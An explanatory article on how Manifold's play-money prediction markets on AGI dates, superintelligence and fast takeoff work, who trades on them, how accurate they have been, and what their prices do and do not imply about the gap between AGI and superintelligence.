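# Manifold's markets on AGI dates, fast takeoff and AI extinction as evidence on takeoff speed

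## How Manifold works, who trades there, and what takeoff speed means

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021, according to the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*. Its users bet on elections, sport and one another's New Year's resolutions. They also bet on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, when superintelligence (ASI) will follow, and whether AI will cause human extinction. AGI means roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and ASI means AI that surpasses people in virtually all intellectual domains. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or how suddenly its effects arrive in the world. People who argue about takeoff speed often quote the prices of these markets.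 The value of such a price as evidence depends a good deal on how much a trader stands to gain by correcting it, and how soon.

### From a share price to a probability

Traders buy YES or NO shares on a yes-or-no question. A YES share pays one unit of the site's currency, mana (Ṁ), if the question resolves yes, and nothing otherwise. A NO share pays Ṁ1 if the question resolves no.

Suppose a market stands at 25% and a trader spends Ṁ100 on YES shares at that price. Each share costs Ṁ0.25, so she gets 400. If the answer is yes, she collects Ṁ400, a profit of Ṁ300, and if it is no, she loses her Ṁ100. If she thinks the chance of yes is *p*, she expects her shares to return Ṁ400*p* on average, which is more than she paid when *p* is above 0.25. Whoever takes the other side pays Ṁ300 for 400 NO shares and expects a profit if they think the chance is below 25%. The price settles when the mana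 bet by people who think it is too low balances the mana bet by people who think it is too high, and Manifold displays that price as the probability.

Traders can often bet without waiting for another person to take the other side, because an automated market maker always offers a price. The market maker is a pool of mana governed by a formula that raises the price as people buy YES. When the pool is small, a small bet moves the price a lot.

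Anyone can write a question, and the writer normally resolves it, meaning they decide how it came out. Writers may use their own judgement, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Moderators and staff can also cancel a market (an N/A resolution), which undoes the trades and returns everyone's mana. A trader is therefore forecasting both the event and how the writer will interpret it. These hardly differ for an election, but the writer's interpretation of a question about AGI may be harder to forecast than the event itself.

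### Mana, loans and the cost of waiting

New users receive 1,000 mana (Ṁ1,000) and can buy more, but they can't exchange it for cash. They can spend it on bets, new questions and subsidies to questions. For some years they could also donate it to charity. Manifold's *Why pivot* said the company was on track to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, mostly from a grant, while users had bought about $130,000 of mana.

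The dollar value of mana has changed over time, so an amount in mana means little without its date. Thunberg (2024), in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, urged users to donate their mana before 1 May 2024, when the rate would go from 100 to 1,000 mana per dollar. Manifold wanted to offer cash prizes, which meant treating mana as a liability, and it feared that honouring existing mana at the old rate would leave too little money to run the site. That September it launched "sweepstakes", which let users bet a second currency, sweepcash, and redeem it for dollars. The sweepstakes ended on 28 March 2025, and Stephen Grugett, the chief executive, told investors in Manifold's update that usage had fallen short of expectations. A user commenting on Manifold's *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation* recalled that the rate later returned to 100 mana per dollar.

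Waiting is a bigger problem for questions about AI. If everybody knows that a question closing in five years will resolve yes, a YES share bought at 95% still returns only about 5.3% over the whole period, or roughly 1% a year. A trader who can earn more by betting on next month's news has no reason to buy, so the price stays at 95%. The long wait also weakens the incentive to correct any other price on a distant question.

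Loans reduce this but don't remove it. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* analyzes the older system, in which the site lent a trader 1% of the mana still locked in a bet each day and took the loans back when the market resolved. After *T* days, the trader had received a fraction 1 − 0.99^*T* of the stake in loans, which is 6.8% after a week, 63% after a hundred days and about 97% after a year. One trader in a Manifold discussion pointed out that the loans never return the full stake, so a bet with no expected profit is still worse than no bet.

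The company rebuilt the system in January 2026. By April the rules gave every user small interest-free daily loans and offered subscribers larger ones at 0.03% a day, with limits on total borrowing and on borrowing against any single market. The company also tried paying 5% annual interest on open positions, which directly compensates traders for waiting, but withdrew the payments because, according to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), users were creating fake markets to collect them. Several commenters there pointed out that once a trader reaches the cap on total loans, each long bet crowds out a quicker one. One described seeing a return of over 5% on a three-year market but having no mana left to invest.

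*Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a user who noticed that markets on sure things rarely get close to 100%, and who borrowed heavily from other users and from the platform, apparently to profit from the gap. He then lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. He tried to clear the debt by getting a market on the 2025 Canadian election resolved wrongly and repaying his creditors before anyone could react. The transfers were reversed, and he finished about Ṁ5 million in debt. He was still right about the gap. The last few points at either end of the scale partly compensate traders for waiting until a market resolves, so a distant event can trade at 4% even when most people think it is much less likely.

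### Two meanings of takeoff speed

The post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen definitions, two of which matter for these markets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from a system of roughly human-level intelligence to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Most Manifold markets on the subject use a similar measure, the time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence (the AGI–ASI gap). Their threshold for superintelligence is usually lower than Bostrom's, since a system can outdo people in virtually every field without outdoing all of humanity combined. The labels can also differ, since a market that counted anything under a year as fast would include much of what Bostrom called moderate.

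Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented upheaval. If output never doubles within a year, neither label applies.

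The same events can count as a slow takeoff by one measure and a fast takeoff by the other. Suppose AI systems short of AGI double world output over four years, and then a laboratory builds AGI and, three weeks later, superintelligence. That would be slow by Christiano's test and fast by the AGI–ASI gap. The results would be reversed if a laboratory took five years to get from AGI to superintelligence while the economy barely grew and then jumped. A market price on one measure is therefore poor evidence about the other.

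Each also has a practical weakness as the subject of a bet. Tobias Baumann, whose own definition appears in the same post, objected to thresholds such as "human-level" because AI is likely to pass people in some fields long before others. The AGI–ASI gap needs two such thresholds. World output is easier to agree on, but a four-year doubling takes four years to observe, and a trader's mana is tied up in the bet during that time.

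### Who trades

When a Manifold user asked why at least half of the trending questions seemed to be about AI, another answered that many of the site's first users came from LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also traded on Manifold, started that forum, and the danger of AI destroying humanity has long been a major topic there. LessWrong is the centre of the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning and probability. This community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and funds much work on AI risk.

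Some of Manifold's early money came from rationalist and effective altruist circles. It had seed funding from the grants programme of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, which rationalists read widely, and Alexander calls himself an early funder in the blog's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). A user-written Manifold market, *Will OpenPhil think it's better to spend mana creating EA prediction markets*, says the founders also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund. In a comment reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), Marcus Abramovitch, then Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, described forecasting as "more of a game that EAs like to play". The social side also leans towards AI, and Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that nearly all the attention at the 2026 meeting of Manifest, the annual prediction-market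 conference, went to AI systems that forecast.

There is little survey evidence about Manifold's users. In *Survey Results Pt. 4*, a user's poll of other users, 108 people answered that nothing happens after death. Nine expected a superintelligence or some advanced technology to resurrect them, and eight expected heaven or hell. The respondents were volunteers, so the results give a rough impression of the users but not reliable proportions.

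Grugett told investors in March 2025 that a significant fraction of Manifold's active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the trading firm Jane Street and similar companies. He gave no figure, and he was proposing to earn money by recruiting for such firms. An episode from May 2023 is better evidence of how well informed the users are about AI.

On 20 May that year, a user called Quinesweeper opened markets on whether another prominent statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was then collecting signatures for one, a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Traders who didn't know about the statement pushed the May market from 50% down to 10%. Another user kept buying YES, and bets of around Ṁ300, then worth about $3, made the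 price jump. Within days, people who had seen the text and the release date joined in. The Center asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets.

Some insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could accumulate more shares cheaply. One of the site's best traders was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but put the chance of a statement in May at only 55%, and lost mana. On 30 May the researcher Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, waited for it to go public and then raised the price from 59% to 92%. The Center announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

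The market gave outsiders more than a week's warning, so some traders clearly knew things about AI that the public did not. But they knew a planned date, much as an employee of an AI company may know how the next model scores on a test. Nobody has seen a document that gives the length of the AGI–ASI gap, so on that question the same traders have only theories, many of them taken from the same essays.

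That matters because well-informed people can be wrong together. A market corrects a mistake when someone who disagrees bets against it, or when the question resolves and those who were wrong lose mana. If nearly everyone on the site assumes that the first AGI will quickly improve itself, few will bet against a price based on that assumption, and nobody loses mana through a resolution while a question stays open for twenty years. A sceptical economist elsewhere has little reason to join, since she could not withdraw her winnings. Shared leanings are also visible in political markets. In January 2024, Manifold favoured Joe Biden for president while Polymarket, a real-money market, favoured Donald Trump. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024), Alexander attributed the difference to Manifold having many young people and rationalists and Polymarket having many gamblers.

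### The accuracy record

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the events they give a 60% chance happen. Manifold's *Calibration* page tracks this by sampling past trades on resolved yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders. A copy from March 2026 covers 91,000 trades and gives a Brier score of 0.173. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

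Most outside comparisons put Manifold somewhat behind its rivals. On 64 questions that also ran on Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts without betting, *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* found a worse Brier score for Manifold (0.107) than for Metaculus (0.084). *Manifold Markets isn't very good* argues that Manifold has a consistent bias towards YES. The comparison site brier.fyi gave Manifold a D. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* considered that harsh because, although real-money markets tend to do better on the same questions, Manifold's prices are still calibrated and it covers far more questions.

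Elections have drawn the most attention as a test of Manifold's accuracy, but they provide limited evidence. Manifold did better than real-money markets on the 2022 American midterms, but the races in one election are highly correlated, as *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* notes, so a site can do better than others by favoring the right party that year. Just before the 2024 presidential election, which Trump won, Manifold and other sites without real money gave him about a 50% chance, and the real-money markets about 60%. Benjamin Shindel, who had set up a Manifold market on whether the site would beat Polymarket, reported soon afterwards that Polymarket looked better because it had given Trump higher odds in basically every swing state.

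Alexander calculated in *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* (Astral Codex Ten) that the presidential result should change people's minds very little. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the winner's chance was 50% rather than 60% should be 88% sure afterwards, because (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) is about 0.88.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, from August 2026, provides rough but useful evidence on longer questions. It compared prices three days after opening, halfway through, and three days before resolution. Early prices were about 8 percentage points too high on average, and the error shrank to about 1 point by the end. It also measured skill as 1 − Brier / (*b*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of questions that resolved yes. A score of zero means the prices were no better than quoting that share every time. Markets that took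 a year to resolve scored close to zero shortly after opening. The 4,215 markets tagged as AI scored 0.165 early on and 0.637 just before resolution, and the 464 on AI safety scored 0.109 and 0.656.

These figures have limitations. A reader objected that the author had excluded markets with short lives or few traders, though nobody could have known in advance which markets those would be. The author agreed and said he would hide the post while he looked for a fix. More than 6,000 New Year's resolutions, of which only 16% came true, probably account for much of the tilt towards YES. The best-known AGI markets have been open for years with many traders, so a score taken three days after opening is a harsh measure of their accuracy. The rise towards the end is less surprising because much of the relevant news is known by then.

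Markets on AGI and takeoff have nothing comparable to that last stretch yet. Calibration figures count only resolved questions, which favours questions that settle quickly, and a market that closes in 2040 adds nothing to them today. Even when a hundred markets on the date of AGI resolve, they won't provide a hundred independent tests, because they all depend on the same event, much like the Senate races of a single year. The questions are also hard to word precisely. Christiano wrote thorough rules for a market on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but superintelligence has no equivalent of a medal's published cut-off. A question's author may have left the site long before anyone needs a ruling, and a correct YES bet on human extinction could never pay out.

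## What the AGI-date markets measure

People who quote a Manifold date for AGI usually take it from one of two sources. A user called RemNi wrote a series of yes-or-no markets on whether AGI will arrive before 2024, before 2025 and so on up to 2048. Manifold's own account runs a single market on the year in which an AI could pass a demanding Turing test, and the site's AGI countdown takes its date from that market. The two sources define AGI differently and summarize traders' opinions differently, so their dates aren't interchangeable.

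### RemNi's series

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and the other markets in its series define AGI as AI that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". The definition also lists abilities such as planning and abstract thought. The last two, to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", later caused trouble. Each market resolves YES if someone creates and publicly announces such a system before the year in its title. In a comment on *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, RemNi admitted to having found no satisfactory list of criteria and promised to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means.

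Each market covers everything up to its date, so the difference between two neighbouring prices is the chance that AGI arrives in one particular year. Around 10 April 2025, the prices listed in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* were 52% for "before 2029", 65% for "before 2030" and 66% for "before 2031". Few traders can have believed the implied chances of 13% for 2029 and 1% for 2030. "Before 2039" was also a point below "before 2038", even though anything that happens before 2038 also happens before 2039. Traders have little reason to correct prices on such distant questions, so the later dates are weak evidence, and commentators mostly quote the earlier ones.

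| Date of price | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 14% | – | 47% | 57% |
| 3 April 2025 | 4% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| About 10 April 2025 | 5% | 19% | 34% | 52% |
| September to early November 2025 | 1.1% | 6% | 14–15% | – |
| April to May 2026 | closed | 3% | 15% | 29% |

Manifold's probability for "Before 2028" fell by about two thirds in 2025 and then stopped changing. It was 15% on 29 October 2025, in mid-December (when Manifold counted 278 traders) and in May 2026.

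Part of any such fall comes from time passing without AGI. In April 2025 traders gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2026 and a 34% chance of arriving before 2028. If 2025 ended without AGI, the second figure should have dropped to (0.34 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 31%. That accounts for only three points of the nineteen-point fall.

Prices are easier to compare when the markets have the same time left to run. In early April 2025, the "before 2028" market had about two years and nine months left and traded at 25%, then at 34% a week later. A year later, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* had the same time left and stood at 29%. Traders in April 2026 therefore thought AGI was about as far away as traders had a year earlier. They thought it was further away than traders had at the start of 2025, when a market with three years left stood at 47%.

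### The series loses its author

In mid-March 2025 the moderator dreev told traders that RemNi had deleted the account. That left nobody to define "learn quickly", and dreev asked whether the series could follow Manifold's Turing-test market instead.

Many traders disliked the idea. One had been betting because he thought a Turing test was a poor criterion. Others argued that RemNi had deliberately required more than a Turing test, and that learning from experience was what AI still lacked. But a trader pointed out that someone could count the notes a Claude model kept while playing Pokémon as learning, while someone else might require a system that constantly retrains itself.

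A second candidate was the "drop-in remote worker", a phrase from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an AI that a company could take on like a new employee and leave alone with a project for weeks. This candidate had more support, but some traders objected that an AI might do the job without learning from experience. One user wanted to resolve the whole series N/A and start again with clearer rules. Another replied that taking back people's profits years later would make the site worse.

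Several of the people arguing had mana at stake. dreev disclosed in Manifold's discussion that he was betting heavily on NO. He expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy, which would have helped his bets, but he leaned towards the Turing test, partly to avoid accusations of bias. Another user asked for moderators without positions to take over. During the argument, a single Ṁ4,000 purchase of NO shares lowered "before 2026" from 10% to 5% in a market with around 300 traders.

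Another moderator, Stralor, settled the matter on 2 November 2025 by tying the series to Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, a market that dreev wrote and bets in. If that market resolves NO for a given year and all earlier ones, RemNi's market resolves NO too. If it resolves YES, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" before deciding. A YES therefore needs two favourable decisions. If traders think the first has a 20% chance, and the second a 75% chance given the first, they should put YES at 15%.

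The series now resolves according to a much smaller market. In October 2025 that market had 40 traders and a trading volume of Ṁ7,218, while "before 2026" alone had 341 traders and Ṁ290,000. The smaller market's definition of AGI was unfinished, and its description included a warning in capital letters not to trade yet. dreev had decided that physical skills don't matter and that an AI both slower and more expensive than a human worker doesn't count. He liked a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI as competent, expert or virtuoso, but hadn't chosen which grade to require. He had also decided that the AI need not be publicly available, whereas RemNi's rules require a public announcement.

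The markets for 2024 and 2025 resolved NO. "Before 2026" stood at 1.1% two months before its deadline. Traders evidently didn't think AGI had arrived in time, because "before 2027" was trading at 3% in May 2026, and AGI before 2026 would have made that market certain to resolve YES.

### Why the price fell

Expectations of AI progress did change in 2025. According to Wiblin (2026), forecast dates for transformative AI moved earlier early in the year, after OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, but in the second half they became later than they had been before those models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how confident the companies sounded at the start. In January, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company knew how to build AGI. When someone asked why "before 2027" had dropped, a Manifold user gave a similar account, adding that most people had missed how good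 the new models were because few had tried them at their most powerful settings.

The same user noticed a problem with this explanation. The price had begun to fall before OpenAI released o3 in April, well before the mood turned. A different trader suggested that people had realized RemNi was gone and expected moderators to be stricter. That fits the timing of the spring drop, since "before 2028" went from 47% to 25% between early 2025 and 3 April, and dreev's announcement came in March. It fits the autumn less well, since Manifold had "before 2028" at 14% two days after Stralor's ruling, one point lower than the week before. Traders may have expected the ruling, but most of the drop had already happened.

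A market with clearer rules provides a rough check on RemNi's. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a scoring system by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues. The system compares an AI with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. The market requires a score above 95% and a release to customers. In December 2025 its price implied a 19% chance of this before 2028, close to the 15% in RemNi's market. Only 11 people had traded, so the agreement could be luck, but it suggests that fear of strict moderators wasn't the main reason RemNi's price was low by then.

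Thin trading explains some of the movement too. The jump from 25% to 34% within a week in April is hard to connect to any news about AI, and one Ṁ4,000 bet had just halved the price of a neighbouring market. Thin trading can't explain the whole decline, because the price stayed near 15% for more than six months, and anyone who thought that was too low could have bought.

AI kept improving while these prices fell. In a study that traders discussed in April 2025, people who talked to GPT-4.5 and a human for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. In February 2026 traders posted a *Nature* article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. That month an account run by three instances of Claude Opus 4.6 was trading on Manifold. It had found mispriced weather markets and lost Ṁ100 on the Super Bowl. The account commented on the "before 2027" market that the three instances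 were far from AGI because they had no lasting memory and had to reconstruct their work from notes. The market was at 5% then, according to Manifold, and at 3% in May.

Prices can fall while AI improves, because RemNi's definition requires every intellectual ability and one missing ability is enough for a NO. The standard can also rise. dreev wrote that AI kept acquiring abilities he would once have thought required AGI, so he wanted a definition that wouldn't resolve YES on a technicality. In Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says*, future users will decide what counts as AGI by voting each year on whether it existed the year before. Only five people had traded in that market. A price of 15% for "before 2028" is best read as the chance that Manifold's moderators will be satisfied that AI can do everything by then. AI could transform research or the economy well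 before that.

### The Turing-test countdown

Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* predict the year in which an AI will be able to pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". In such a test, judges exchange text messages with an AI and with people, all of whom try to convince the judges that they are human. The market's description refers to a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether an AI would pass such a test by 2029, and to a Metaculus question with harder conditions. In the Metaculus version, the judges are experts in AI, the human participants have PhD-level knowledge of a science or engineering field, and each interview lasts at least two hours, whereas GPT-4.5's conversations lasted five minutes.

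About 1,100 people have traded in this market, several times as many as in any of RemNi's. They buy shares in individual years, and the site calculates the headline year by multiplying each year by its probability and adding up the results. The headline year is therefore a mean, even though the market's stated aim is to find the community's median.

A trader noticed the difference between the mean and the median in spring 2025. The headline date was 2031, but the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, so traders thought an AI would more likely than not be able to pass by the end of 2029. Both figures were correct, because very late dates raise the mean, while the median depends only on how much probability lies on either side of it. If the 62% centred on 2027, the remaining 38% must have averaged around mid-2037, since 0.62 × 2027 + 0.38 × 2037.5 ≈ 2031. A separate Manifold market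 on the Kurzweil bet stood at 58% in April, which also points to a median in 2029 or a little earlier.

The market's final year, 2049, makes the mean harder to interpret. Traders treat it as "2049 or later", so someone who expects AGI in 2100, or never, buys shares in 2049. The mean therefore can't go past 2049, however late traders expect AGI to arrive. A bet that moves ten percentage points of probability from 2028 to 2049 also adds about two years to the mean, but may not change the median.

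Traders also doubt that anyone will hold the test. One thought the organization that hosts the Kurzweil bet would arrange one in 2029, but nobody knew of plans for an earlier one. AI companies train their models to be honest and to admit that they are AI, so to pass the test, a company would have to train a model to deceive people for hours. One trader called the market "fundamentally flawed" for this reason and sold his shares in early 2026. The rules require only an AI capable of passing, so Manifold could in principle resolve the market without a formal test. But a trader who expects AGI in 2028 and no convincing test for decades should buy shares in the late years.

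Manifold's headline AGI date has moved a great deal. It was 2032 in late 2024. In early 2025 a trader asked what had moved it from 2027 to 2029, and by early April it was 2031. A month later it was 2034, after only about Ṁ10,000 of further trading, which brought the total to about Ṁ980,000. On one day in March 2026 the site showed 2036 at one point and 2038 at another, with no new comments in between.

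An archived copy of Manifold's page from May 2026 shows an AGI date of 2046, but that figure is probably out of date. The copy lacks comments from February 2026 that appear in the March copies. The headline date therefore most likely reached 2046 during the previous autumn or winter and then fell by about a decade, rather than moving fifteen years later over the thirteen months to May.

A mean of 2046 is an extreme forecast for this market. If no year counts as later than 2049, that mean allows at most a 30% chance of 2039 or earlier, because those years are at least ten years before the limit and the mean is only three years before it. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had an estimate of May 2029 from 175 forecasters. It's hard to think of news that would have moved Manifold's traders so far from that estimate and then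 most of the way back.

A few large bets on the last years in the market's range are a more likely cause. In 2024 a trader warned that one person could swing the expected year unless others were ready to reverse the move. This was partly because this type of market didn't yet allow limit orders, which wait for a price the trader has chosen. He had seen 2043 trading at three times the price of 2042 and 2044, and it jumped to 13% as he was writing.

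### How commentators use the prices

Early in 2025, RemNi's series put the chance of AGI before 2028 at close to even, while the median on Metaculus' main AGI question was the middle of 2030. Someone could agree with both forecasts, despite the gap of two and a half years, by expecting robotics to take longer. RemNi's definition covers only intellectual tasks, whereas Metaculus' question requires a single system that can pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from its instructions, and reach set scores on tests of academic knowledge and programming. Soon afterwards a trader announced that the gap between the two sites had closed because both gave 2030. He was using Manifold's Turing-test headline figure, which is based on a different definition from Metaculus' and is a mean rather than a median.

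A column in The Information on prediction markets and AGI made a looser comparison, reporting that Manifold's traders thought it "a coin flip" whether AGI would come before or after 2036. The column probably dates from December 2025, because it gives odds for "next year" and describes a November 2025 forecast by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as recent. It doesn't name the market. The figure may have come from the Turing-test market, whose headline date was 2036 in March 2026, or from Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which had 23 traders and a mean of 2036.38 in April 2026. If it came from either of these, "coin flip" is a mistake, and the even-odds date was probably earlier. RemNi's "before 2036" market would justify the phrase if it had fallen to about 50%, but it was at 76% in April 2025.

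The same column gave the real-money markets' odds that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026 as 11% to 15%. RemNi's "before 2027" was at about 5% around that time. A company can announce AGI whenever it suits its marketing, so the higher figure doesn't mean real-money bettors were more optimistic about the technology.

Ren and Khoja (2025) credit the Manifold community for many of the questions in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, but the probabilities are their own. They give a 65% chance that someone develops Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027. Two weeks earlier, "before 2028" traded at 15% on Manifold.

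Definitions explain part of that gap. An AI that its developer uses only internally would meet Ren and Khoja's definition, while RemNi's rules require a public announcement and the ability to learn from experience. Ren and Khoja also put an 80% chance on a major breakthrough in continual learning by the end of 2028, meaning an AI that learns from its mistakes over weeks of work and generally doesn't repeat them. Manifold's traders had called continual learning the main thing AI still lacked, and four months later they gave AGI a 29% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

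## What the markets say about the speed of takeoff

RemNi also wrote a series of markets on superintelligence, which might seem to let us measure the AGI–ASI gap by subtracting one date from the other. Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?* uses the usual definition of superintelligence and explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

### Subtracting the dates

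Around 10 April 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of AGI before 2029 at 52% and of superintelligence before 2034 at 54%. These were the earliest deadlines in each series priced above 50%, so the median date was in 2028 for AGI and in 2033 for superintelligence. One trader who noticed the same medians asked why people expected a five-year wait. The trader argued that once AGI existed, companies would invest far more in the next step, and AGI could automate AI research and produce superintelligence within a year.

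Two people replied on Manifold. One thought shortages of data, computing power or energy could slow progress, but agreed that a median of five years was too long. The other expected developing superintelligence to be a huge geopolitical project, limited by hardware supply and lasting from 2027 to 2031.

The prices don't imply that the median gap between AGI and superintelligence is five years. Suppose there are three equally likely futures. In the first, AGI and superintelligence both arrive in 2026. In the second, AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2040. In the third, both arrive in 2033. The median dates are 2028 for AGI and 2033 for superintelligence, five years apart, but the gaps are zero, twelve and zero years, so the median gap is zero. If superintelligence came in 2033 instead of 2026 in the first future, both median dates would stay the same, but the median gap would be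 seven years.

Averages don't have this problem, since the average gap always equals the difference between the average dates. But RemNi's markets don't provide averages, because the last market listed in the superintelligence series was "before 2036". Manifold had that at 59% that spring, which left about 40% of the probability on 2036 or later, or never, with no further breakdown.

The prices do limit how likely a short gap between AGI and superintelligence can be. If AGI arrives before 2030 and superintelligence follows within a year, superintelligence must arrive before 2031. Traders gave AGI before 2030 a 65% chance, but superintelligence before 2031 only a 34% chance. These prices imply at least a 31% chance that AGI arrives before 2030 and superintelligence takes more than a year to follow. The same subtraction gives a minimum chance for longer gaps.

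| Gap longer than | AGI price | ASI price | Minimum chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65% (before 2030) | 34% (before 2031) | 31% |
| 2 years | 65% (before 2030) | 40% (before 2032) | 25% |
| 3 years | 65% (before 2030) | 47% (before 2033) | 18% |
| 4 years | 65% (before 2030) | 54% (before 2034) | 11% |
| 5 years | 65% (before 2030) | 60% (before 2035) | 5% |

Someone could accept every price in both series and still put the chance of a gap longer than five years at only 5%. They could assign at most 34 of the 65 percentage points for AGI before 2030, or about half (34/65 ≈ 52%), to scenarios with a gap of a year or less. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI come with a bang?* defines a fast takeoff as one with a gap of under two years. By that definition, the April prices implied at least a 25% chance of a slow takeoff.

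Both a fast and a slow scenario fit within these limits. In the fast one, AGI automates research and produces superintelligence within months in about half of the futures where it arrives before 2030. In the other half, AGI hits an obstacle and superintelligence takes many years. In the slow scenario, the futures with the earliest AGI also have the earliest superintelligence. AGI arrives before 2028 in 34% of futures, and in those futures superintelligence arrives before 2031. The median future has AGI in late 2028 and superintelligence in mid-2033, and hardly any future has a gap of less than a year.

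The choice between these stories depends on whether a late AGI would also mean a late superintelligence. *Forecasting AGI*, which treats Manifold's prices as a cumulative distribution, suggests that if AGI arrives after 2029, it might have been harder to build than expected. If the same difficulty also delayed superintelligence, the slow story would be more plausible. But a late AGI might also have far more computing power available, which would shorten the gap between the two. A market on the length of that gap could in principle settle the question, but separate markets on the two dates can't.

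The limits also depend on how accurate the prices are. The 65% for "AGI before 2030" looked too high compared with the markets for the years on either side. Replacing it with 59%, halfway between those two prices, would lower the one-year minimum only from 31% to 30%, because the prices for AGI before 2029 and ASI before 2030 give nearly the same result. Another copy from that spring gives a minimum of 27%. It also has AGI before 2029 at 48%, which moves the median for AGI into 2029. Only 63 people had traded in "ASI before 2031", and the total volume was Ṁ15,000. Traders could also leave errors of a percentage point or more uncorrected, as they did with the impossible prices for AGI before 2038 and before 2039.

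Both series also rely on public announcements. If a laboratory kept its AGI secret for two years while using it to build superintelligence, then announced both on the same day, the markets would record no gap between them.

### Asking about the gap directly

In Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, traders bet on the date of a fast takeoff. A takeoff counts as fast only if, within six months of the first AGI, someone creates a superintelligence and a superintelligence causes major social, political or environmental change. By March 2025, 16 people had traded about Ṁ1,000 in this market. By February 2026, 20 people had traded Ṁ1,700.

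The answers' probabilities added up to about 133% in March 2025 and 115% in February 2026. Some of the excess is harmless because the answers overlap (anything that happens before 2027 also happens before 2030). But "before 2030" and "after 2030 or never" can't both be right, and in March 2025 they were at 42% and 76%. A trader could have bought a NO share in the first for Ṁ0.58 and one in the second for Ṁ0.24. At least one would have paid Ṁ1, guaranteeing a profit of 22%. Nobody had corrected the prices, probably because the market doesn't close until 2032 and even a small bet would have used up most of the profit.

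The 42% also conflicts with RemNi's series. A fast takeoff before 2030 requires superintelligence before 2030, and traders in that series gave that only a 22% chance a few weeks later. Differences in wording can hardly explain a gap of twenty points.

By February 2026, Manifold had "before 2030" at 20% and "after 2030 or never" at 84%. The 84% covers slow takeoffs, but also a fast takeoff in 2035 and a future in which nobody ever builds AGI, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of a slow takeoff. The market still had "before 2025" at 1.3%, more than a year after that deadline passed.

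The market lists solutions to "long-standing problems in math or physics" among its examples of major change, and one or two such examples are enough. In 2026, AI solved several famous mathematical problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. These results don't count by themselves, because the rules require an AGI or superintelligence to be responsible for them, and an AI is an AGI only if experts generally agree that it is.

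Experts could still agree later that some system from 2026 was the first AGI. The six months would then have started when a laboratory created it, and could be over before anyone knew they had begun. The mathematical results might satisfy the second condition in retrospect, but the first condition would still require a superintelligence within those six months. The essay on Metaculus covered part of this problem when it warned that narrow systems might already be capable of Nobel-worthy discoveries.

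Another Manifold market resolves by monthly polls of the site's users instead of expert judgement. In one poll, users vote on whether "weak" AGI exists. In a second, which was due to begin in September 2024, they vote on whether superintelligence exists. "Weak" means only that the system needn't be able to handle physical objects, and the polls leave everything else undefined. The count starts in the first month when more users vote yes than no on AGI. The market resolves NO if seven months or more pass before a majority also votes yes on superintelligence, and YES otherwise.

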